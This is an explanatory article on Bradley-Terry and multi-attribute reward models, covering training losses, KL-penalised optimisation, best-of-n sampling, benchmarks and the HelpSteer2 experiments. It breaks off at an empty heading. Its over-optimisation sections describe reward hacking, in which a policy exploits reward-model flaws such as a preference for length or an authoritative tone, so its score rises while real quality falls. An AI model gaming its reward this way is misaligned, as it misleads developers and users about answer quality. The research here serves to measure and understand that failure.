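# Multi-attribute and Bradley-Terry reward models: over-optimisation and scarce labels

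## What are the two kinds of reward model, and what is over-optimisation?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of language models build reward models because training requires grades for millions of answers, more than people can provide. People grade a sample of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their grades. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

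Annotators grade answers in two ways. They can compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which produces a preference pair. They can also rate a single answer on several qualities, such as 3 out of 4 for correctness and 1 out of 4 for verbosity, and each rating is an attribute label. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from preference pairs and has one output. A multi-attribute reward model, which many papers call "multi-objective", learns from attribute labels and has one output per quality.

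### Scores from preference pairs

The Bradley-Terry model is decades older than neural language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons: every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another depends on their two strengths. For language models the items are answers and the strengths are the reward model's scores. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, write the probability that answer A beats answer B as

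exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(score of A) turns this into σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, on average over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

Suppose the network scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the network gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each training step changes the weights to widen the gap between chosen and rejected, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has a size of one minus the probability. This is 0.27 for the original pair but less than 0.01 for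 a pair with a gap of 5, so the weight changes come mostly from pairs that the network ranks wrongly or only just correctly.

Now add 100 to both scores. The difference between 101.2 and 100.2 is still 1.0, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no absolute meaning: 1.2 is neither good nor bad until there is another answer to the same prompt to set it against. The constant can even change from prompt to prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, the paper behind NVIDIA's dataset of rated answers, write this as r′ = r + f(x), where x is the prompt and f is any function at all; r′ fits the preference pairs exactly as well as r does. An answer with a score of 4 on one prompt need not be better than an answer with a score of 2 on another. (The gaps do mean something. Doubling both scores in the example widens the gap to 2.0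 and moves the probability to 0.88.)

### Scores from attribute labels

The HelpSteer2 annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Higher ratings are better for the first three, but complexity and verbosity describe how an answer is written, and a high rating on them doesn't mean the answer is better.

A multi-attribute reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves by ordinary regression. For each answer, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings, summed over the attributes (or averaged, which changes only the scale). Suppose annotators rated an answer 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the network predicts 3.5, 3.8, 3.9, 1.6 and 2.3. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.55. This loss doesn't depend on a second answer. Adding 100 to every prediction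 would greatly increase the loss, because the ratings fix the zero point, and a predicted 4 for correctness is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage over Bradley-Terry scores, and it is one if annotators use the scale in the same way for a recipe as for a legal question.

Five numbers are awkward to train towards, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining them into one. Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no weight on complexity or verbosity, which gives the invented answer above a score of 7.07. They chose these weights because this combination best separated chosen from rejected answers on the prompts of a public benchmark. The weights therefore suit ranking pairs, but this doesn't show that they also suit training a policy.

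### Backbone and heads

The two kinds of reward model have nearly identical architectures. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are built. Each starts with a pre-trained language model whose last layer, the one that predicts the next word, has been removed. The remaining layers, called the backbone, take the prompt and answer as one text and convert it into a long list of numbers, the feature vector. A small linear layer, called the head, then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products.

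A Bradley-Terry model has one such set of weights, and a model for the HelpSteer2 attributes has five. If the feature vector has 4,096 entries, the Bradley-Terry head has 4,096 weights and the attribute head has 20,480, while the backbone has billions. Training usually adjusts the backbone and head together, so the choice between preference pairs and attribute labels affects what the backbone learns to represent more than it affects the shape of the network. A developer can also put both heads on one backbone and train them jointly, as Zhang and colleagues do.

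### Putting the score to use

In policy training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy maximises

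average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. For each answer the trained policy generates, we divide the answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalises the divergence.

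Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact solution of this trade-off. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. With λ at 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Practical training runs stop well before they reach that solution, but it indicates how strongly training favours the answers with the highest scores, even when those scores are wrong. The arbitrary per-prompt constant of a Bradley-Terry model cancels in the rescaling, so in principle it doesn't affect the ideal policy. Wang and colleagues worry about its effect in practical training, where the loss doesn't account for offsets that differ between prompts.

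The other common method is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone. Draw n answers to a prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, and the usual formula for its distance from the old one is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking all the answers that the policy could give by their score. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any value of u. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), which is the factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer at u. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm over the winning answers, and it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and about 5 for n = 405, the top of the range in Zhang and colleagues'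 experiments. Each further unit of KL takes almost three times as many samples.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula many papers had treated as exact is an upper bound, and that the true KL can be much smaller. Their example is a policy with two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n sampling can at most pick the better answer every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when no single answer is likely to appear twice among the n draws, which is usually true for long free-text answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

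### Over-optimisation and how to measure it

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later the policy drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone dominate the score. Reward hacking is the broad term for exploiting flaws in a reward. Over-optimisation is narrower and refers to the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

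True quality, in that definition, is hard to measure. Practitioners had often seen over-optimisation, but tracking it through a training run takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a second reward model, and researchers' methods for measuring over-optimisation derive from this design.

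The researchers treated the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score, as the truth. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They used 100,000 such comparisons, holding back 10% for testing, to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each of which gives a proxy score. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation. The proxy score rose, while the gold score rose more slowly and then fell.

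Two simple curves fit the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, they are

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

In both formulas, α is the early gain and β is the rate at which further optimisation reduces it; their values depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. Drawing more samples than that gives worse answers with better proxy scores. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues note that its form probably fails very close to d = 0, where the slope would be infinite. The best-of-n form is more credible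 than most fitted curves because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to out-of-distribution answers, meaning answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn that length is good, and optimisation would then produce answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Random error in the proxy does not explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal spread, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, but half as fast as the proxy score.

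Several of their other findings affect how to read later experiments. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so KL values are not comparable between the two methods. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve of gold score against KL, without raising the curve. They suspected that this last result depends on their training settings.

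Every proxy in the experiment had a single output and learned from comparisons, so the curves describe only Bradley-Terry models, which greatly limits their use for comparing the two kinds of reward model. The gold score is also a network's output. If human annotators reward answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their judgements will do the same, and the experiment cannot detect it.

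Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, and beyond that only more comparisons help. The measured peaks fit this prediction. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, although log M does almost as well at 99.0%; with larger proxies, the tests favour the square root. Either way, adding comparisons brings only small gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M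 from 2.5 to 3.6.

### What the benchmarks measure

Gold-score curves are laborious to produce, and most published comparisons of reward models use ranking benchmarks, of which three come up again and again.

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model gets a point when it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

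*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version. It has 1,865 prompts across six domains, and most are previously unused questions from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first version.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones, usually from the same language model, and varies the length and formatting of both. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, leading reward models ranked only 46.6% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

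All three measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Resistance to over-optimisation depends on how the model scores the answers found by searching for high scores, so a model can rank accurately and still resist over-optimisation poorly. For example, a reward model might rank perfectly except for one kind of bad answer, which makes up one in 200 answers and which it scores above everything else. About 1% of random pairs include such an answer, so the model's accuracy is about 99%. But best-of-16 sampling would select a bad answer of this kind on about 8% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 would do so on more than 99%.

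Evidence from real reward models is consistent with this. Malik and colleagues used 113 of them for best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL of at most 1.84, which is gentle optimisation by the standards of Gao and colleagues' curves. The link was much weaker when they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because they and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs a reward model with a good benchmark score, but that a good score doesn't guarantee a good policy.

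Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores predict results after training. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench correlates strongly with policy quality after PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a competing benchmark, reports a negative correlation between RewardBench score and RLHF results among the best reward models. Such findings vary partly because a reward model's accuracy depends on the answers used to measure it. During training, the reward model scores only answers generated by the current policy, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from the policy's. *CriticHack* (2026), on visual reward models for robots, likewise treats static ranking accuracy as an imperfect guide to results after optimisation.

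An example from RM-Bench shows that a reward model can rank one pair of answers correctly and still prefer a wrong answer. For a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy with "entanglement" wrongly substituted for "superposition", so it ranked that pair correctly. But it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer, so best-of-3 sampling over the three answers would return it. According to *reWordBench* (2025), small transformations of the input often push top RewardBench models below chance accuracy. During training, a policy generates millions of variations in wording, and the updates reinforce those that raise the score.

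## Which kind ranks answers better when both are trained on the same data?

By 2024, reward models of both kinds ranked near the top of RewardBench, but nobody could tell from their scores which kind was better, because the models also differed in base model, prompts, answers and annotators. Any of these can move a score by several points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They collected ratings and comparisons for the same answers, and trained both kinds of model from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

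The two kinds ranked answers about equally well, as long as the Bradley-Terry model learned how strongly annotators preferred an answer, not just which one they preferred. Ratings on extra attributes did not improve the ranking. Both findings are two years old and come from one base model and one benchmark.

### Why earlier comparisons were confounded

A fair comparison needs the same prompts and answers for both models, and labels that annotators gave in the format each model will use. Researchers who have only ratings can convert them into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. But two answers that both received a 3 for helpfulness then produce no pair, even if most people reading them side by side would pick the same one. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on such converted pairs and got weak results, which could have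 been wrongly blamed on the Bradley-Terry loss instead of the data.

The labels also have to be clean enough for a difference to show. If both kinds of model score close to chance, we can't tell which is better. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, where guessing scores 50%, Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters scored at most 60% after training on any of three older human-labelled datasets, but more than 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

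A model can score higher on the benchmark because its training labels came from the same source as the benchmark's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a rival reward model, scored 91.4 on the harder chat questions, and NVIDIA's best model scored 85.7. Where human annotators had labelled the right answer, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other. Where GPT-4 had labelled it, Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points. Its training data included GPT-4's judgements, so much of its lead may come from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

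### Two kinds of label for the same answers

Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer2 attributes, and then chose one of six statements, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. Three to five people labelled each pair.

For each pair, the researchers then averaged the three judgements closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three judgements were more than two steps apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

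Cleaning raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings reached 0.791. Removing judgements that disagree necessarily raises agreement among the rest, so the 0.878 describes the training set and is weak evidence of how reliably people compare answers.

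The two kinds of model were trained on closely but not exactly matched data. The regression models trained for two passes on HelpSteer2, which has about 20,000 rated answers. The Bradley-Terry models trained for only one pass on the roughly 13,500 answers in the cleaned pairs, because a second pass led to overfitting. Training a regression model took three times as much computing as training a Bradley-Terry model.

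### Three ways to use strength of preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. Let Δ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and let m be the strength of the preference: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

plain: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m × log σ(Δ)

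The margin loss comes from Meta's work on Llama 2, and the scaled loss was new. They behave quite differently on the same pair:

| Predicted gap Δ | Strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

When annotators call an answer much better, a score gap of 3 gives the same margin loss as a gap of 0 gives under the plain loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In the third row, the network ranked the pair correctly, yet its margin loss is 2.13. The loss is the same in the fourth row, where annotators had only a slight preference and the network ranked the pair backwards.

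The scaled loss keeps the same target but changes how much each pair counts. A "much better" pair has the same effect as a "slightly better" pair that appears three times in the data. The losses differ most when the model ranks a pair badly wrong. In the last row, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 2.86 under the scaled loss, while under the plain and margin losses it cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more errors on slight preferences than on strong ones, and the scaled loss gives slight preferences the least weight.

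The scaled loss also changes what the score means. Suppose 70% of annotators find answer A slightly better than B, and 30% find B much better than A. The plain loss ranks A higher because most annotators prefer it. The scaled loss multiplies each share by the strength of preference, here 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "much". That gives A 0.7 and B 0.9, so B ranks higher. (The researchers merged the annotators' choices into one label per pair, so in their data this weighting happens across similar pairs, not within one.) The scaled loss therefore ranks answers by average strength of preference, much as regression ranks them by average rating. It would not be surprising if the two reached similar accuracy.

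### The RewardBench results

| Model | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
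| Scaled, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Bradley-Terry trails helpfulness regression by 1.5 points on RewardBench with the plain loss, but by only 0.3 points with the scaled loss. If every prompt counted equally, an accuracy of 93% on RewardBench would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a 0.3-point gap is no evidence for either kind. Small gaps are even weaker evidence here because the researchers tested up to four checkpoints from each training run on RewardBench and reported the best.

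Cleaning the data mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of model. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs on which annotators' judgements differed widely, the model that had scored 93.7 fell to 92.7. When they also used every annotator's judgement instead of only the three closest to each other, it fell to 92.3.

The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points below the model that learned helpfulness alone, despite a considerable advantage from having its weights tuned on the test benchmark. To combine its five outputs into one score, the researchers tried every set of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and picked the one that scored best on RewardBench itself. Some of those combinations used only the helpfulness output. The best regression model in the comparison, which tied with Bradley-Terry, therefore predicts only a rating of overall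 helpfulness.

The annotators' written reasons suggest why the other ratings added so little. A language model sorted these reasons by topic and found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Complexity hardly affects which answer people prefer. Coherence could matter, but the answers in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 on it, so it does little to distinguish them. Correctness clearly matters, but people who rate helpfulness probably take it into account already. Attribute scores could still be useful for something other than ranking, such as making a reward harder to exploit.

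The highest scores came from training on both kinds of label in turn. The researchers first trained the helpfulness regression model, then replaced its loss with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss and continued on the preference pairs, which raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7. Several control experiments narrow down the cause:

- With ratings converted into pairs in place of the real comparisons, the second stage reached 92.9, no better than the model it started from. The gain therefore needs the comparisons themselves and not just the change of loss.
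- With the plain or margin loss in the second stage, the score was 92.7 or 93.0, again no gain.
- In the reverse order, with Bradley-Terry first and regression second, the score was 92.2. Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, so a regression stage that has to predict ratings from 0 to 4 starts with enormous errors.
- Without 42 training prompts that shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt, the score was 93.3. That is more than half of the gain gone, although the helpfulness model might also have scored lower without those prompts.

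The last step, weight extrapolation, raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1 without further training. It takes the change in weights from the regression model to the Bradley-Terry model and continues it in the same direction. The researchers tried nearly 30 values for how far to extrapolate, so some of the 0.4-point gain may be luck. The final score was the highest among more than 140 models on RewardBench on 1 October 2024.

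They also used the data to train a language model that reads both answers together and writes which is better. It scored 90.0 at most, and 88.1 when it also had to write out the annotators' reasons.

### What ratings miss and what they add

Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. Across the dataset, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlates at 0.90 with the strength of preference. The disagreements are concentrated in pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. These make up about 27% of all pairs, and annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of them, so roughly one pair in eight has a preference that the ratings don't reflect.

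Part of that 45.5% may be an artefact of the method. Annotators could not mark a tie, so a person who saw no difference still had to choose an answer. If every annotator picked "slightly better" for one answer or the other at random, three annotators would all agree a quarter of the time. At least three out of four would agree 62.5% of the time, and at least three out of five would always agree. The cleaning step keeps the three closest judgements, so it would record this chance agreement as a consistent preference. The control experiment is better evidence that comparisons hold extra information, because real comparisons improved the helpfulness model and converted ratings did not.

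The instructions to annotators suggest one source of the extra information. When comparing answers, annotators had to consider first whether each answer followed instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If all else was equal, they were to prefer the shorter answer. Formatting is not one of the five rated attributes. The rating scale is also coarse, with only five steps from useless to perfect.

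The regression model's advantage is that its ratings have meaning on their own. Its predictions mostly fall between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. A developer selecting training examples can keep only answers rated above 3.5, which excludes every answer to a prompt that has only bad ones. The best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer at −15 was as likely to be a rejected answer as a chosen one. A developer can use these scores to pick the best of ten answers to a prompt, but not to tell whether that answer is good.

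Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated based on the range of the predictions, but that range doesn't show whether answers with a predicted 3 receive an average human rating of 3. They recommend regression models for filtering data and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. The advice on reinforcement learning is based on ranking accuracy, and the most accurate Bradley-Terry model was first trained on ratings.

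### Is the Bradley-Terry form needed at all?

The tie raises the question of whether the Bradley-Terry formula itself improves the ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) examines this first in theory and then in more than 12,000 small experiments.

The Bradley-Terry model is usually used to rank competitors that each take part in many comparisons, such as sports teams or chatbots. One public chatbot ranking covered 130 language models with 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual answers, but each typically takes part in only one comparison. Estimating separate strengths for N answers takes on the order of N log N comparisons, while a preference dataset has N/2. The method can work only because the network computes each score from features of the answer, so what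 it learns from one pair carries over to others.

Sun and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes fixed features and a smooth true score. The guarantee is of little practical use because the error bound shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, β measures smoothness and α describes how rarely comparisons are one-sided. With α = 1, β = 2 and 2,000 features, this is about n^(−0.002), and halving this takes around 2^500 times as many comparisons. Real networks presumably learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

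Their second argument is that a reward model only has to put answers in the correct order, even if its probabilities are wrong. Best-of-n sampling picks the same answer if we replace every score by its cube, or by any other increasing function of the score. The argument doesn't hold for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

An ordinary classifier is enough if the reward model only needs to put answers in order. Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label each winning answer 1 and each losing answer 0, and train a network to predict the label from one answer at a time. The score is the predicted log-odds of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, a stronger answer has a better chance against every opponent, so ranking answers to the same prompt by their chance of winning gives the same order as ranking them by strength,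 provided they face the same opponents.

To compare the classifier with the Bradley-Terry model, the researchers had six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters answer prompts from two public datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The preference labels came from a gold reward model, with errors added deliberately and more often when two answers had similar gold scores. Both reward models were small networks trained on fixed features. Each then picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and the gold reward model scored its choice. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier did better overall and lost less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%.

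The classifier did better than the Bradley-Terry model when labels were noisy, even though the simulated errors followed the sigmoid curve that model assumes. However, the networks had only three layers and worked on frozen features, and the researchers used one fixed set of training settings throughout. A 70-billion-parameter model whose whole backbone is trained may behave differently. The classifier also learns from the same wins and losses as the Bradley-Terry model, so its success shows that the formula can be replaced, but is not evidence in favour of ratings.

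A Bradley-Terry score can carry an arbitrary constant for each prompt only because both answers in a training pair normally share a prompt. Sun and colleagues also trained on pairs of answers to different prompts, and these gave better reward models, especially when the answers to any one prompt were of similar quality. A gold model can easily compare answers to different prompts, but a human annotator would have to decide whether a recipe is better as a recipe than a legal explanation is as a legal explanation. The experiment doesn't show how reliably people can do that.

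### Comparisons since 2024

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 base models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters as both Bradley-Terry and multi-attribute regression models on the same HelpSteer2 data. Their charts compare base models within each kind of training, always against a Llama 3 model of similar size, so they don't show which kind ranks better. The set-up was also uneven, because the Bradley-Terry models used the plain loss, which ignores strength of preference, and trained for one pass, while the regression models trained for two. The researchers fitted the attribute weights on validation pairs instead of on RewardBench, which avoids tuning on the test set but gives the regression models some help from preference data.

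In the same experiments, the choice of base model affected scores far more than the choice between ratings and comparisons, which made a difference of 0.3 points. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. A reward model built on the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2.

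*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which has over 40,000 comparisons. The researchers kept the scaled loss but did not test ratings against comparisons again. Instead, they compared Bradley-Terry with a model that writes a critique before giving a score. That model ranked answers somewhat better but used more than 100 times as much compute per answer.

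They also stopped using RewardBench, on which the best models had passed 95%. In its mathematics section, correct answers put the result in a box and wrong ones put it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by recognising the layout. This makes the 2024 tie weaker evidence, since two models with near-perfect scores on a flawed test will look alike even if one is better.

The 2024 winner, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, scores 70.7 on RM-Bench, and 48.0 on the pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the 2024 preference pairs with the scaled loss, starting from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of a regression model. It scored 77.3 overall and 64.5 on the pairs with misleading style. Because the base model and the recipe both changed, we can't tell from these scores whether the regression stage, which had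 helped on RewardBench, helps or hurts on RM-Bench.

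## Why are good attribute labels scarce, and what does scarcity do to the scores?

Reward models trained on attribute ratings ranked answers as well as those trained on comparisons when both kinds of label covered the same answers and the backbone had 70 billion parameters. Few developers can repeat that experiment. HelpSteer2, one of the few public datasets with careful human attribute ratings, covers about 21,000 answers, while the largest public preference datasets contain millions of pairs. On small backbones, models trained only on attribute labels usually rank answers worse than models trained only on pairs, and some do no better than chance. The shortage of labels explains part of this gap, but the backbone and the choice of attributes also matter.

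### How people rated HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues took more than 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. Their annotators were about 1,000 people in the United States, hired through Scale AI. They left out code and languages other than English because they could not expect these annotators to judge either. Each prompt came with two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models.

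The guidelines described what each point on the scale meant. For correctness, annotators also ticked boxes if an answer contained false or irrelevant information, left out something important, or failed to challenge a mistake in the prompt. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues had found that this gave better calibrated ratings, since annotators are less likely to give both answers a 3 when one is much better.

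At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so about one in five needed the two extra raters. The researchers then kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best. The vendor had at least two people review every annotation, and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers also dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. In all, the dataset excludes about half of the annotations.

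This care seems to have helped. The original HelpSteer dataset of 2023 had over 37,000 answers but only one rater for each. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 66.1 on RewardBench after training on it, and 88.8 after training on the smaller HelpSteer2. The gain can't all be due to better rating, because the answers in the older dataset came from a single, weaker model.

Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose at each stage but stayed low for three of the five attributes:

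| Attribute | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, after quality control | Kappa, final | Standard deviation of ratings | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

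The last filter looked only at helpfulness. It raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085 and on complexity by only 0.011.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that people rated carelessly. This version of kappa is one minus a ratio. The top of the ratio is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same answer, and the bottom is the same quantity for ratings paired at random, which is about twice the variance. For helpfulness, the bottom is 2 × 1.27², or 3.2. A kappa of 0.791 then implies an average squared difference of 0.67, so two raters were typically about 0.8 points apart. For coherence, the bottom is 2 × 0.65², or 0.84, and a kappa of 0.428 implies a typical difference of 0.7 points. (These figures are approximate, because the published standard deviations describe the merged ratings.)

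So raters disagreed about as much on coherence as on helpfulness. But because the answers differed much less in coherence, disagreement between raters makes up a larger share of the variation in the coherence labels used to train a reward model. The same is true of complexity and verbosity. Merging three ratings reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The helpfulness and correctness labels are weak in a different way, because they are nearly the same label. Their correlation is 0.94, so either one accounts for 89% of the variation in the other. Answers that are correct but unhelpful must be rare in the dataset, so a model has few examples to learn the difference from. Wang and colleagues warn that the dataset doesn't represent all combinations of attributes equally and that a model may do badly on the rare ones.

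### What the ratings cost

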